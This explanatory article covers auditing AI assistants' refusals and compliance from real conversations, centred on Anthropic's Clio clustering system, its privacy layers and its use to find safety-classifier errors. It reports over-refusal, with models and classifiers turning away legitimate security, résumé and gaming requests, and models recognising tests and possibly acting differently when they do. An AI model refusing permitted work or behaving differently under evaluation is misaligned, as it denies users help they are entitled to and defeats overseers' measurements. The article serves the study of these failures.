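# Auditing AI refusals and compliance from real conversations while protecting users' privacy

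## What an audit of refusals and compliance has to find out

Companies that run AI assistants keep records of millions of conversations with users. An audit of refusals and compliance checks those records for requests the model declined but should have answered, and for requests it answered but should have declined. Developers also owe their users privacy, so most audit methods aim to find these mistakes without having staff read conversations indiscriminately.

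The difficult cases are gray-zone requests, whose wording does not show whether they come from a legitimate user or from someone planning harm. Suppose a user pastes in the public notice of a flaw in a popular web server and asks how attackers exploit it. A system administrator might ask this to learn whether her own machines are exposed and what traces an attack would leave in the logs. A criminal might ask the same question to break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch, the update that fixes the flaw. In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that attackers can sometimes build an exploit (a working attack) from a public report or a patch, but that defenders gain more from such reports than attackers do.

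*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models wrongly refuse legitimate requests. It used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate because the contest authorized the work. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. When a prompt with such words also stated that the user had permission, the refusal rate was 50%.

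Those rates describe old models, but the pattern still matters to auditors. Judging by the published rates, the alarming words appeared in about one prompt in twenty, so roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were responses to prompts without them. A keyword search would have missed most of the mistaken refusals.

### How a model weighs a request it cannot verify

An audit needs a standard for what the model should have done, and developers increasingly write that standard down and train on it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, sets out the values and behavior the company wants from Claude. It replaces an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations, because Anthropic believes a model needs the reasons behind a principle to judge situations that nobody foresaw. Askell and Carlsmith, the constitution's main writers, acknowledge a drawback that matters for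 an audit, which is that violations are harder to identify when a model relies on judgment than when it follows clear rules.

For borderline requests, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response for everyone who might plausibly have sent it. So many people message Claude that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas. Claude can probably answer, because most senders are probably curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and the few with bad intentions gain little from it. Claude should be more hesitant if the user demands detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home, even if they could find them elsewhere.

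A small formula captures much of this reasoning, though Anthropic does not write one. Let *p* be the share of senders who mean harm, *B* the average benefit of an answer to an honest sender, and *H* the average harm that the answer adds in the hands of a dishonest one, beyond what that person could have done anyway. Answering is the better policy when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*

If one sender in 1,000 means harm, refusing is better only when *H* is more than 999 times *B*. Anthropic thinks some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could cause harm with them. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to the other users is high.

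With the web server flaw, much depends on *H*. A general explanation of the flaw adds little to the public notice, but finished attack code for a flaw announced yesterday could add a great deal. Context also matters, so Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who wants the knife to kill his sister. For a few subjects, such as weapons capable of mass casualties, Anthropic sets fixed prohibitions instead of leaving the model to weigh each case.

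Under this way of deciding, a single transcript is weak evidence of a mistake. If a criminal received the general account of the flaw, the outcome was bad, but the decision may still have been right, because the same answer also helped the administrators. Anthropic accepts that Claude will sometimes do mildly harmful things in gray areas, and tells it not to act as if it were the last line of defense, because other safeguards exist. To judge the decision, an auditor therefore needs to know something about everyone else who sends that kind of request.

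### Refusals, blocks and partial answers

An AI assistant may decline a request on its own, as a result of its training. A safety classifier, which is a separate model that flags or blocks exchanges, may also cut the exchange off regardless of what the assistant would have done. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, a classifier's block returns the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber", while Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Counting stop reasons therefore misses every refusal that Claude wrote itself, and a person or an automated system has to examine the text to find those.

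Some wrongful blocks are deliberate. To let fewer dangerous requests through, Anthropic gave the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so they also block many harmless requests the company would prefer to allow. Anthropic classes questions about historical vulnerabilities as benign and exploit development as a high-risk use that the classifiers should block. A conversation about the web server flaw could move from the first to the second within a few messages.

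According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who does the work and under what authorization, and a user's unverified word can't establish either. Anthropic therefore checks outside the chat, through its *Cyber Verification Program*, in which security professionals prove their identity and describe their work in return for looser safeguards. They should still expect some "model refusals and classifier blocks" on permitted work.

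Anthropic's billing rules suggest that mistaken blocks may be most common in cybersecurity. As of September 2026, Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests that a classifier blocks before any output. It does charge for such blocks when they concern biology, the development of competing AI models or attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, because it measures few false alarms in those areas.

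A blocked request may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request in the Claude apps, the request goes by default to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The classifiers also check files, search results and whatever else the model reads, so something the user never typed may cause a block. An auditor who looks only at the user's message could misjudge both why the request was blocked and how the block affected the user.

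Partial answers are harder to classify. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give them. Its earlier model o3 had fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. The newer training puts less weight on the user's presumed intent and scores each response for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, *h* × *s*, so a plainly unsafe answer gets nothing, however useful it is, and a curt refusal gets little. This favors general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with useful alternatives. For the web server flaw, such an answer might explain how the flaw works and how to fix it, but leave out the attack code.

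A yes-or-no count of refusals cannot record a response like that, which may give the administrator too little help or still give the criminal too much. Under Anthropic's constitution, a watered-down answer is a failure if Claude does not tell the user that it is holding back. Averages can also mislead. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) is a benchmark that gives models benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. Some models looked safe overall but handled the matched versions inconsistently.

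### Counting the two errors

Over-refusal means declining a request the model should have answered, and wrongful compliance means answering one it should have declined. These do not correspond exactly to a classifier's errors, which are false positives (harmless exchanges it flags) and false negatives (harmful exchanges it misses). A false positive becomes an over-refusal only if the flag leads to a block, and a false negative becomes wrongful compliance only if the assistant then helps.

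Prevalence is how often something occurs in the whole body of conversations. A classifier's precision is the share of the exchanges it flags that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags. The counts below are invented and assume a classifier that catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
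| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Prevalence here is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve flags fall on harmless exchanges, even though the classifier flags only 1% of harmless exchanges. If harmful exchanges were ten times as common and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 48%. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence.

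Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged exchanges. To estimate recall, they have to find the ten harmful exchanges among the 98,911 that the classifier let pass, and a reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding any. Rare mistaken refusals are hard to find for the same reason. The table also assumes that someone knows which exchanges are harmful. Yuan and colleagues call intent "relatively subjective" and give the request "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example. Their own automated grader, they say, tends to label some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

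### Why developers use real conversations and do not simply read them

Developers could test a model without users' records by writing the prompts themselves. Such tests remain the better tool for rare and severe dangers, but they cover only what their writers thought of. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), test writers also tend to choose situations that have caused trouble before, so the failure rate on a test may be a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

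Models can also recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Depending on the model, the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

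Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested may not reveal whether it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute findings that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

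Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognize a test, not whether they act on that recognition. A model that does act on it could err in either direction, refusing an alarming request because it takes the request for a safety test, or complying because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. Production conversations, meaning exchanges between real users and a deployed model, reduce this worry. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 labeled real traffic as test-like 5.4% of the time and traditional test sets almost 100% of the time. The test sets OpenAI named were mainly artificial coding tasks, so the gap may be smaller for a well-written set of gray-zone questions.

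The case for using production conversations is strong, but reading them without restriction is a poor way to do it. Users share medical worries, unreleased code and details of their employers' systems with an assistant, and they did not write those messages for its developer's staff. For its study, OpenAI used only chats from users who allow their data to improve its models, and it automatically removed identifying information before the analysis. Removing that information makes gray-zone decisions harder to audit, because the employer's name or job title that identifies the administrator may also be the best evidence that she is one. Privacy also limits outside research. OpenAI notes that laboratories usually cannot share real conversations with independent researchers.

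There would be too many conversations for people to read them all, even if every user agreed to it. OpenAI's study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and one person spending a minute on each would need nearly eleven years of full-time work. Reading only the conversations flagged by a safety filter would take less time but be more unpleasant, because reviewers would spend whole shifts reading threats, hate speech and sexual material.

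Developers can check decisions in four ways that require people to read fewer conversations. They can have a model summarize conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts see descriptions of the groups, as Anthropic does with its system Clio. They can count how often a model or classifier declines requests in live traffic, and compare the rate with and without a new safeguard. They can replay old conversations with a new model and have software grade the new responses. They can also ask people to read a small number of conversations selected by an automated filter or at random.

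## Clio: how Anthropic groups and summarizes conversations

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", is Anthropic's system for summarizing and grouping production conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) explains how the system works and reports tests of its accuracy and privacy. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, according to an August 2026 note on its shorter article for the public, also called *Clio* (Anthropic, 2024).

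Anthropic built Clio so that analysts can explore groups of conversations without deciding in advance what to look for. An analyst might notice, for example, that the model keeps refusing requests on a harmless topic that no test covered.

### From a message to a map

A Clio run begins with a sample of conversations. For its survey of general use, Anthropic drew one million conversations at random from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Analysts can narrow a sample by having Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, as they did to find conversations about the 2024 US election.

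For some other runs, Anthropic sampled individual responses and kept the latest one drawn from each conversation. This favors long conversations, because a conversation with twenty responses is up to twenty times as likely to be selected as a conversation with one. An audit that sampled this way would probably undercount users who gave up after one refusal.

Claude then answers several questions about each conversation. Tamkin and colleagues call each recorded attribute a facet. Ordinary software can compute simple facets, such as the number of turns, while Claude supplies those that require reading, such as the language or the user's overall request. Claude describes the request in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out proper nouns and personal details, to be specific about harmful subjects, and to "assume neither good nor bad faith".

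One of the paper's examples comes from WildChat, a public dataset of real chatbot conversations. A user wrote "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". Claude summarized this as a request for code or guidance on reducing graphics processor (GPU) use while fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new data). In doing so, Claude corrected the grammar and left out the function name, trainer.train.

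Next, a separate model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, so software can treat each summary as a point in space and measure the distance between any two. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* provisional centers, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this sum small:

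Σᵢ ‖*xᵢ* − *c*(*i*)‖²

Here *xᵢ* is the embedding of summary *i*, and *c*(*i*) is the center of its cluster. Anthropic adjusts *k* to the size of the sample and may use many thousands of clusters. It keeps the exact values secret because they could help abusers work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked well even though conversations form a continuum. Because there are no clear gaps between types of conversation, some cluster boundaries are arbitrary. For example, requests to explain the web server flaw and requests for code that exploits it might be in the same cluster in one run and in separate clusters in another.

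To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from it and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. Claude then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words, which should distinguish the cluster from its neighbors. The WildChat question about graphics processors went into a cluster titled "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".

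Claude then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Software embeds the clusters' titles and descriptions and uses them to group the clusters into neighborhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. The process repeats until the top level is small enough to browse, and the number of categories shrinks by about the same factor each time. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels in all, the middle level has about 100 categories.

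In the WildChat example, the middle category was "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", and the top one was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The top category also contained a philosophical question about concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". An auditor would learn little from a refusal rate for such a broad category and would need to work with the smaller clusters.

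Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or as a map. The map shows the embeddings flattened into two dimensions, without changing the clusters. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, a news report based partly on a demonstration, less popular topics often appear as islands that can reveal uses Anthropic had not expected. Analysts can also color the map by any other facet, such as language.

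Clio was cheap to run even at 2024 prices. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for the summaries, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about refusals would have added about $33, because Claude would have needed to read every conversation again.

### Looking for mistaken refusals

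Tamkin and colleagues write that an analyst using the map might, for example, "color the clusters by the fraction of refusals." Members of the Clio team described the next steps in a video, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted in his blog post *Clio*. They look at clusters with high refusal rates and judge whether Claude should be helping with those topics. Where the refusals are clearly mistaken, Anthropic hires people to write new training examples on the topic and uses a model to generate more. It does not train Claude on the conversations that revealed the problem.

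A cluster is a suitable unit for judging Claude's decisions as policies because it shows how Claude responded to many people who made roughly the same request. The analyst still has to decide whether the requests were similar enough to deserve the same answer.

Suppose the map has a hypothetical cluster of 2,000 conversations about how attackers exploit published web server flaws, and Claude refused in 30% of them. It refused in 3% of the conversations in a neighboring cluster, also hypothetical, about installing patches. The difference deserves attention, but the 600 refusals in the first cluster could have very different causes. Claude may have refused 600 requests for finished attack code and answered 1,400 requests for an explanation, which could be the right policy. Or it may have refused 600 people and fully answered the same question for 1,400 others, in which case at least some of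 its decisions were wrong.

An analyst cannot separate these cases by refusal rate alone, but could add a facet for whether the user wanted working code and then compare refusal rates for the two kinds of request within the cluster. This would help if Claude could classify the requests reliably and both groups were large enough for Clio to display.

The refusal question also needs careful wording. A yes-or-no facet cannot record partial answers from Claude, and it gives a single result for the whole conversation, even if Claude refused at first and then helped after the user explained the purpose. The paper includes its questions about the user's request, the task, the language and the level of concern, but no question about refusals.

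Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's societal impacts team, told Platformer that Clio might be able to find cases where Claude fails to follow its constitution or struggles with a trade-off. For this broader audit, Claude would have to judge conduct, which is harder than naming a topic.

### The four privacy layers

Anthropic defines private information broadly. It includes anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Four layers of protection are supposed to keep this information from analysts:

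- Claude leaves private details out of the conversation summaries.
- The system discards any cluster below an aggregation threshold, the minimum number of separate accounts and conversations it must contain.
- Claude leaves private details out of cluster titles and descriptions.
- Claude checks the finished titles and descriptions, and the system removes any cluster that still contains private information.

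The paper gives no figure for the aggregation threshold. Willison says the goal is at least 1,000 users per cluster. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's cost estimate, which assumes clusters of 100 conversations, unless Anthropic uses larger clusters in practice or the 1,000 includes users outside the sample.

To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate text for privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant the text could identify an individual or a small number of people, and 5 meant it had no identifying details. They accepted scores of 3 or more. A 3 meant the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. The scale measures how identifiable someone is, not how sensitive the subject is, so a description of an unnamed user's suicidal thoughts can score 5.

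In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, meaning a score of 1 or 2. After summarizing, the share fell to about 1.5%. Among the cluster descriptions, which are what analysts see, almost all scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored 3 or below. Tamkin and colleagues call the remaining level "undetectable". (Elsewhere they list the sample for this test as 25,000 conversations.)

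A test of 5,000 conversations could miss private information that appears rarely but often enough to matter in a larger run. At 100 conversations per cluster, the test would produce only about 50 clusters. If no private information were found in them, the true rate could still be almost 6% of clusters, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 25,000 conversations and about 250 clusters, that upper limit would fall to a little over 1%.

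The result also depends on the model that gave the scores. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 examples, and it distinguished private from non-private text with 98% accuracy. But they made the private examples by inserting fictional details into clean cluster descriptions. Private details left in real descriptions may be harder to spot, especially if the models that write the descriptions and the model that checks them tend to miss the same things.

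Clio offers no formal guarantee of privacy, and Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions. Differential privacy, the best-known guarantee of this kind, sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what is published. *Urania* (2025) proposes a differentially private version of Clio's method, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from Clio's output.

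Anthropic also runs Clio for safety purposes without some of these protections. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees cannot access raw conversations when they use Clio for research, but Anthropic can trace results from safety runs back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues add that safety runs omit the aggregation thresholds and the final privacy check, and that only a few authorized staff may see the results. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team can read conversations flagged for violating Anthropic's rules.

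A research analyst who finds a high refusal rate for the web server flaw must rely on titles, descriptions and counts. Authorized safety staff can open examples to confirm what Claude refused or supplied, but this intrudes more on those users' privacy.

### How accurate the summaries and clusters are

To check Clio's summaries, reviewers had to read real conversations, which Anthropic allows a small number of employees to do for limited purposes. They compared 200 conversations with their summaries. Half were random, and half came from conversations whose last turn Anthropic's safety systems had flagged as potentially harmful. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate overall, with 93% for the random conversations and 98% for the flagged ones. Because the random sample had only 100 conversations, the true accuracy for ordinary traffic could plausibly be between 86% and 97%.

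Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics. When summarizing them, Claude sometimes left out some of the user's requests, and it typically kept the more harmful ones. If the administrator spent an hour on routine maintenance and asked one question about exploiting the flaw, the summary might mention only that question. Clio could then put her conversation in a cluster about attacks, despite it being mostly about maintenance.

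The reviewers and Claude also scored the same 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning or potentially harmful they were. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.84. This statistic compares rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Claude and the reviewers therefore ranked the conversations similarly, but their actual scores may have differed. If a model scored every conversation exactly one point higher than the reviewers did, the correlation would still be 1.

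The choice of conversations probably made agreement easier, because half had already been flagged and half were ordinary, so many pairs would have been simple to rank. A set of only borderline requests would be a harder test. The score also applies to the whole conversation, so a dangerous request might receive the same score whether Claude answered or refused it. The score therefore does not measure wrongful compliance, although Anthropic has used it to look for errors in its safety classifiers.

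Reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters, 100 from random conversations and 83 from flagged ones. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these mistakes were subtle, such as placing a request to analyze a stock in a cluster about business case studies. The reviewers judged 99% of the cluster titles accurate for random conversations and 96% for flagged ones. The inaccurate titles for flagged conversations were usually too generic about the type of harm. This would be a problem for an auditor of gray-zone decisions, because a title such as "Assist with hacking" could cover both explaining a flaw and writing code to exploit it.

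Errors from separate steps can add up. If summary and cluster errors were independent, about one in ten randomly chosen conversations would have a bad summary, a wrong cluster or both. Tamkin and colleagues therefore also tested several steps together, using artificial conversations whose topics they already knew.

Anthropic tested Clio on synthetic conversations whose topics were already known. Researchers wrote a list of broad categories by hand, then had a version of Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals propose narrower topics. Claude wrote the users' messages, in 15 languages and a range of tones and lengths, and replied as if to a real person. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without seeing the original categories, then matched its clusters to the list. It put 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations in the right one of 20 categories, compared with the 5%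 expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary topics was above 92% in every language.

On 19,488 conversations about harmful or unethical subjects, Clio's accuracy was 84% across 18 categories, so its error rate was 16% instead of 6%. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude was evasive both when it wrote the conversations, which made the test data worse, and when it processed them. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. The 84% may therefore understate how well Clio would do on real conversations about these subjects.

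The drop is a concern for gray-zone work, though. Clio had to distinguish broad categories, such as illegal drug manufacturing and dangerous do-it-yourself medicine, but auditors need finer distinctions within one subject. The evasiveness that makes a model refuse a legitimate question could also make it describe that question vaguely when it serves as the auditor.

Even a modest number of misplaced conversations can distort a refusal rate. Suppose Claude refuses 2% of requests for help defending a server and 90% of requests for attack code. If 16% of the conversations in the defensive cluster were really requests for attack code, the cluster's refusal rate would be

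0.84 × 2% + 0.16 × 90% ≈ 16%

That is eight times the true rate for defensive requests, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that Claude was turning away system administrators. This is an extreme case, since misplaced conversations would normally be spread over many clusters. But even if 3% of the conversations were misplaced, the share reviewers found by hand, the measured refusal rate would be 4.6%, more than double the true rate.

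None of these tests measured how well Claude recognizes a refusal. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing the 2024 accuracy figures for facets about the model's behavior, because the original tests covered only topics.

Each question still needs testing, even with newer models. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same tool with their own questions about how people work with AI. For each question, they labeled 10 WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. With the first drafts of the questions, the labels agreed only 56% of the time. Rewording the questions raised this to 100%, but they tested the new wording on the same conversations they had used to find the mistakes, so agreement on new conversations was probably lower. Anthropic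 (2026) notes that badly worded questions are hard to detect in private data because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

### What the clusters leave out

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot determine a user's intentions. If the administrator and the criminal paste the same notice and ask the same question, Clio should give their conversations similar summaries and put them in the same cluster. A criminal can also lie about the purpose or spread the work over several conversations and several companies' models. Clio has no information about what happens after the chat, so it can't show whether anyone used an answer to patch a server or break into one.

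Privacy protection also removes detail about the request itself. A summary without proper nouns might omit the name of the web server, so an auditor could not tell whether the refusals concern one notorious flaw or dozens of minor ones. But Claude does not follow the rule against proper nouns strictly. Its summary of another WildChat example named the video game Minecraft.

The published results also exclude business accounts and software that companies build on Claude, which many security professionals are likely to use for their work. A refusal rate for cybersecurity on Claude.ai could therefore reflect a different mix of students, hobbyists, professionals and criminals than is found among Claude's other users.

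Clio is also unsuited to finding rare events. If a cluster needed 1,000 users and each contributed one conversation, a topic would have to make up at least 0.1% of a million-conversation sample to get its own cluster. Rarer topics would disappear or merge into a broader cluster. Repeated refusals of a common kind of harmless question could easily reach that threshold, but a single case in which Claude gave someone serious help with a weapon could not. The lack of a worrying cluster is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove that a behavior never occurred.

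## Clio used to find errors in safety classifiers

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio not only to map topics but also, in late 2024, to look for mistakes in Claude.ai's safety classifiers. These classifiers flag conversations that may break Anthropic's Usage Policy, its rules for using Claude. The researchers had Claude judge the same conversations separately and looked for topics on which its judgments differed from the classifiers'.

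### Comparing concern scores with flags

The sample was 500,000 conversations drawn at random from Free and Pro accounts between October 31 and November 13, 2024. Claude gave each one a concern score on the same 1-to-5 scale as the earlier accuracy test. The scoring instructions gave a friendly chat about books as an example of a 1, a heated but civil political debate as a 2, and explicit threats of violence or illegal activities as a 5. Claude replied with only a number, so an auditor had no explanation of the score to examine.

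For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues calculated the average concern score and the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The Pearson correlation between the two across clusters was 0.71, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so one measure accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other.

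The clusters that don't fit the pattern are the useful ones for an audit. Tamkin and colleagues assumed the concern score was correct, partly because it had correlated at 0.84 with human scores in their earlier test. On that assumption, a cluster with high concern and few flags probably contains false negatives, while one with low concern and many flags probably contains false positives.

The two measures have different units, so an analyst still has to decide how large a gap counts as a disagreement. For example, no established flag rate corresponds to an average concern score of 3.

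Tamkin and colleagues also searched for false positives by clustering only the flagged conversations and looking for clusters with low concern scores. This can show which harmless topics trigger the classifiers, but not what share of conversations on those topics they wrongly flag. For example, 500 wrongly flagged conversations about résumés could be 1% of all résumé conversations or half of them, depending on whether there were 50,000 or 1,000 in total.

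### What the comparison found

The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or job application. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the personal details in these documents made the requests look like attempts to target or track someone, which Anthropic prohibits. In another cluster, the classifiers flagged harmless conversations about choosing profile pictures and headshots.

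Conversations about the game Dungeons & Dragons also caused false alarms. Players describe their characters with lists of weapons, attacks and damage, and the classifiers often flagged these combat statistics as harmful.

Several clusters of wrongly flagged conversations contained programming questions about security or networking. In their public article on Clio, Tamkin and colleagues add web scraping (automatically collecting data from websites) and report that the classifiers occasionally mistook such questions for hacking attempts. The system administrator who asks how attackers exploit a flaw in her web server could easily have been one of these users.

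The classifiers also often missed requests to translate sexually explicit material, although Anthropic's rules prohibited such translations. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content" and 31% of those in one titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

Some conversations in the remaining 40% and 69% may have been acceptable, so these figures are not miss rates. This is especially likely for the role-play cluster, since "sensitive themes" could cover anything from grief to torture.

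The false positives are the more convincing findings. A request to improve a résumé is clearly harmless in most cases, so the conclusion that it was wrongly flagged hardly depends on Claude's score. Questions about network security are much harder to judge by topic, so the score is the main evidence for a false positive.

### How far to trust the concern score

The concern score and the classifiers measured slightly different things. In 2024 Anthropic prohibited using Claude for political campaigning, so a polite campaign email broke its rules but would probably have received a low concern score. If a classifier correctly flagged the email, the comparison would count the flag as a possible false positive. The scoring instructions also listed conversations about possible self-harm as an example of a 4, though a person who asks for support in a crisis is not necessarily breaking any rule.

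The paper is also unclear about which model did the scoring. The main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the appendix with the scoring question names the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The two models could well have scored borderline conversations differently.

A more basic problem is that the judge and the classifiers may make the same mistakes. In an account of how it builds safeguards for Claude, Anthropic describes its classifiers as Claude models with either special instructions or extra training. Suppose a classifier and the judge each miss 30 of the same 100 harmful conversations. If their mistakes were unrelated, the judge would catch about 21 of the classifier's 30 misses. If they missed the same 30, the judge would catch none, and the classifier would appear to have perfect recall.

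The same applies to false positives. If both models treat the word "exploit" as a sign of harm, the administrator's question will get a flag and a high concern score, and her cluster will look like one where the classifier works well. The comparison can therefore reveal errors that the two models don't share, but their agreement is weak evidence that both are right.

People could test this by reading random samples from clusters where the two models agree and from clusters where they disagree. The earlier human check of 200 conversations was too small to show much about any one subject. Harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed could enter it only through the 100 conversations chosen at random.

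### What a cluster average hides

Even a perfect judge would not make the comparison of averages reliable. Consider an invented cluster of 1,000 conversations about the web server flaw. In 800 of them the user wants to protect a server, and the judge gives a score of 2. In the other 200 the user wants to break into one, and the judge gives a 4. The average concern score is therefore 2.4. Two very different classifiers could produce the same flag rate:

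| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 200 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 0 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| Share of the cluster flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Average concern score | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Classifier A makes no mistakes, while Classifier B misses 160 harmful conversations and flags 160 harmless ones, which is no better than flagging one conversation in five at random. Both classifiers would appear at the same point on a chart of cluster averages.

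Averages can also mislead an analyst trying to fix false positives. If 90 of 100 flagged conversations on a topic score 1 and the other ten score 5, the average is 1.4, which looks harmless. Making the classifier ignore that topic would remove 90 false alarms but also miss ten conversations that deserved a flag.

Software could fix this by comparing each conversation's score with its flag before calculating totals. It could count the conversations with a high score and no flag, and those with a low score and a flag, then show analysts only the counts for each cluster. This would distinguish classifier A from classifier B without showing anyone a chat, although errors that a classifier shares with the judge would still go undetected.

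Cluster averages are adequate for some other questions. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Anthropic's researchers matched Claude conversations to occupational tasks, first individually and then by cluster. The two methods gave similar results for the share of use in each occupational category. Clio groups conversations by what users ask for, so conversations in a cluster are likely to fall under the same occupation, but they may still differ in whether they are harmful, particularly when the requests are in the gray zone.

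### Why a classifier error may not be a wrong answer

Tamkin and colleagues note that Claude may have refused harmful requests that a classifier missed, and that Anthropic ran other classifiers they did not study. A cluster of explicit requests with few flags could therefore contain hundreds of wrongful answers or hundreds of refusals. To tell these apart, the auditor would also need to record Claude's responses.

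The consequences of a wrongful flag also vary. According to Anthropic's help page on user safety, its filters may block a response when a detection model flags something as harmful. Anthropic may also temporarily make the filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly violate its policies. Some job seekers may therefore have had a response blocked, while others may never have known about the flag. The comparison did not measure how many were in each group.

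It also did not look for harmless requests that Claude itself refused. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) includes results for Claude Opus 5 on 7,664 prompts from public test sets. A classifier blocked 794 of them before they reached the model, and Opus 5 itself refused another 790. An audit of either the classifier or the model alone would have missed about half of the refusals. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that their makers had labeled benign. Many of the test prompts were written to provoke mistaken refusals, so the proportions in ordinary use could be very different.

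Some false positives are also intentional, as with the wide safety margin Anthropic gave the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. A comparison like Clio's could show which kinds of conversations those blocks affect, but not whether the blocks are justified.

### Weaker privacy rules for safety work

Tamkin and colleagues list the classifier comparison among Clio's safety uses, so it falls under the weaker privacy rules for safety runs. These runs have no aggregation thresholds or final privacy check, and Anthropic can link their results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say the rules are weaker because the company needs to find and act against users who break its rules.

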